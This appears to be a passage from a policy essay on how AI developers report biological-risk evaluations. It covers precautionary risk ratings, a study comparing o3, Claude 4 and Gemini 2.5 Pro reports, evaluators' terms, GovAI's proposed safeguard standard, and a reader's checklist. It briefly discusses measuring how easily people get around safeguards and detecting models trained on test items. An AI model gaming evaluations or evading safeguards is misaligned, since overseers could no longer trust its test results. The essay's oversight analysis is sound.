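With *C* = 1, *L* = 1,000 and *r* = 0.5, the restrictions are worthwhile if *p* is above 0.2%. If *L* is 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.002%. Once the imagined loss is large enough, almost any doubt justifies almost any restriction, so the argument from costs cannot replace evidence about *p*. The argument also gives developers a reason to reduce *C*, for instance by giving vetted scientists access.

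The objection is strongest where no result could have changed the decision. Anthropic's May 2025 process does fairly well by that standard, since the same trial that left Opus 4 in doubt cleared Sonnet 4. The current process does worse for Anthropic's strongest models, which get the stricter safeguards automatically and no longer go through the trial, so no trial result could clear them. That may be the right policy for models this capable, but Anthropic should then present it as a policy rather than a finding.

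A developer can make a precautionary risk rating open to challenge by stating what evidence would lead it to lower the rating. For example, it could write, "We will lower this rating if a trial with at least 300 novices puts the upper limit of the gain below five points." Critics could then dispute the trial or the five-point threshold, and a later result could show that the developer was too cautious.

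### Three model reports from 2025

In October 2025, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti published *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which compares three model reports from that spring with the STREAM reporting standard. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available.

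| Report | Something useful it included | Something important it left out | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | A clear account of how OpenAI had made a protocol test harder | The effect of using an easier version of the virology test | 11 of 20 on the protocol test, 8 of 22 on a set of long biorisk questions |
| Claude 4 | Expert scores on the virology test | A sample question from a private 33-question test of weapons knowledge | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
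| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | Expert scores on the same test | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but their reports made the models hard to compare. Google reported the uncertainty in its results but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores without labelled uncertainty intervals.

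OpenAI had also asked its models to pick one correct answer, whereas SecureBio later recommended asking them to identify every correct statement. In the easier version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared no better. When SecureBio ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed the recommendation, which came out after the o3 report, but a warning that the test might have reached its ceiling would have helped.

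Reed and colleagues then added the missing human scores to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Google's comparison with earlier Gemini models had shown only that the new model was somewhat better. The added scores are imperfect, though, because the virology experts took the harder version of the test.

The overall comparison used 23 criteria. At least one report fully met each of eight, and at least one partly met each of another eight, but none met the remaining seven. No report included an example question or a full account of elicitation, and none described a concrete result that would prove its conclusions wrong. The lack of such a description also makes precautionary ratings hard to challenge.

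Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, all three authors then resolved any disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. The comparison still has limits. McCaslin also led the work on STREAM, which did not exist when the companies wrote their reports. The scores leave out human trials and expert red-teaming, which Anthropic relied on heavily in its decision on Opus 4. A low score therefore means that outsiders could not properly assess the written tests, not that the company's conclusion was wrong.

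### Later reports and open-weight models

The 2026 reports fill some of these gaps. Anthropic published its threshold alongside the results of the planning trial and the virology tasks, and included the human score on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's autumn cards together give expert scores, show the effect of refusals and identify the tests that bear on the rating.

Anthropic's summary table gives a margin of error for the planning trial but not for the written tests. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's cards leave out much of what Anthropic's include. The most valuable improvement is OpenAI's statement that laboratory studies might change its rating for Astra, though it did not say which results would.

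Anyone can alter a model with downloadable weights or run it without the developer's filters, so a safeguard test on the original version is weak support for a low rating. The developer needs to show instead what the model could do in the worst case. OpenAI reported tests of versions of its gpt-oss models that its staff had trained further to bring out their biological ability, and compared them with other open models and its closed model o3. Reflection, which now develops open models, published its small planning trial for Beam, but that trial had no non-AI baseline.

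Outsiders depend less on the developer when a model is open-weight, because they can download it and test it themselves. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, for example, included leading open-weight models in the comparison. Such testing can fill in missing scores, but outsiders cannot learn from it what the developer knew before release or why the developer thought the release was safe.

### Outside evaluators and their terms

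The value of an outside check depends on the terms the evaluator works under. SecureBio publishes its terms, which expand on AEF-1, a standard it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

It asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will use, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received and for how long, and says publicly if the access was too limited for a proper assessment. Time is often short, and for GPT-5.5 it had one week.

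SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, it took suggestions from OpenAI on getting the best performance out of the model but kept control of the testing. It sometimes charges companies for the cost of an assessment and discloses whether it did, but it never accepts payment that depends on the result.

The terms on publication matter most to readers. A developer sees the report in advance and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but has no right to remove findings because they are unfavourable. SecureBio withholds hazardous details and states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It publishes its own report alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody has to rely on a sentence quoted in a system card. It issues corrections if it finds mistakes or changes its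 mind.

It also guards against companies training their models on its tests. It keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it shares. A much higher score on the shared tasks would indicate that a model had been trained on them.

Under these terms, evaluators still depend on companies for access, because a contract cannot guarantee that they will be invited to test the next model. Illinois's mandatory audits will reduce this dependence for checks of legal compliance, but not for scientific judgements about uplift.

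The best evidence that a reviewer can disagree in public comes from outside biology. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to review the part of the February report that covers automated research and rates its risk as very low. METR (2026) replied, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This criticism is more useful to readers than several endorsements would be, because it shows that METR was free to disagree.

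Anthropic's policy has a section on external review, which covers the choice of reviewers, their access and the contents of a review. The Next Web notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the August report but had not done so by publication. Anthropic did have its own model, Claude Mythos 5, compare part of the draft with internal records. In 24 minutes the model produced three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One was that a section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". This internal check is useful, but it is not independent because the model is Anthropic's own product.

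Unlike private evaluators, government institutes can hold classified information about real attackers and do not need a company's fees. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among its outside testers. But the public may learn little from their work. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government what the models could do, and at the government's request it limited the initial release to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI does not say in the card which finding, if any, led to that request.

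### A common format for safeguards

A risk rating that depends on safeguards needs evidence about them, and companies have no agreed way to present that evidence. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposes one in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026).

Its seven recommendations begin with shared tests. Companies would report how well their safeguards perform in each category of biological risk and how often they block harmless requests. Both figures are necessary because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on dangerous requests. Companies would also report, in a standard way, how easily people can get around the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.

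In SecureBio's test after the limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems on the same test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. In the model's card, OpenAI said the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. The test result and OpenAI's claim could both be right, because the first users were a small vetted group and a prompt that the model does not refuse may still get a harmless answer. Without a common standard, a reader cannot tell whether 66% was enough for those users or would be enough for the public.

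GovAI also wants a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, since one model may have strong filters on a public website and weaker ones for approved laboratories. If Anthropic had done these assessments in February and included its human feedback platforms, someone would have had to ask whether the filters were running there.

Under the remaining recommendations, companies would specify how safeguards tighten as uplift grows within a single capability level, which would make a label like "High" more informative when it covers several generations of models. They would also explain how they reassess safeguards after new findings, create access programmes for vetted researchers, and add other oversight where they relax restrictions on the model.

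GovAI also sketches a way to combine the results, including those for access controls and monitoring after release, into overall "safeguard levels". A single level would be easy to compare but could hide one very weak safeguard behind several strong ones, so companies should also publish the separate results.

### A checklist for judging a biological section

- **Claim.** Does the developer say that the model has the capability, that it lacks it, or that the evidence cannot settle the matter? "We treat it as High" belongs with the last of these.
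- **Baseline.** Whom did the model help, and what could the comparison group use? If no people took part, the result is not uplift.
- **Strength of a rule-out.** Did testers use the strongest settings with safeguards off, and does the whole margin of error lie below the threshold?
- **Source of each result.** Did the figures come from this model or an older one?
- **Threshold.** Did the developer set it before seeing the results, and has the wording changed since the last report?
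- **Safeguards.** Does the rating depend on them, and did anyone test them on every service where people can reach the model?
- **Change of mind.** What result would make the developer raise or lower the rating?
- **Outside check.** Who looked at the evidence, what did they see, who paid, and could they have published a disagreement?
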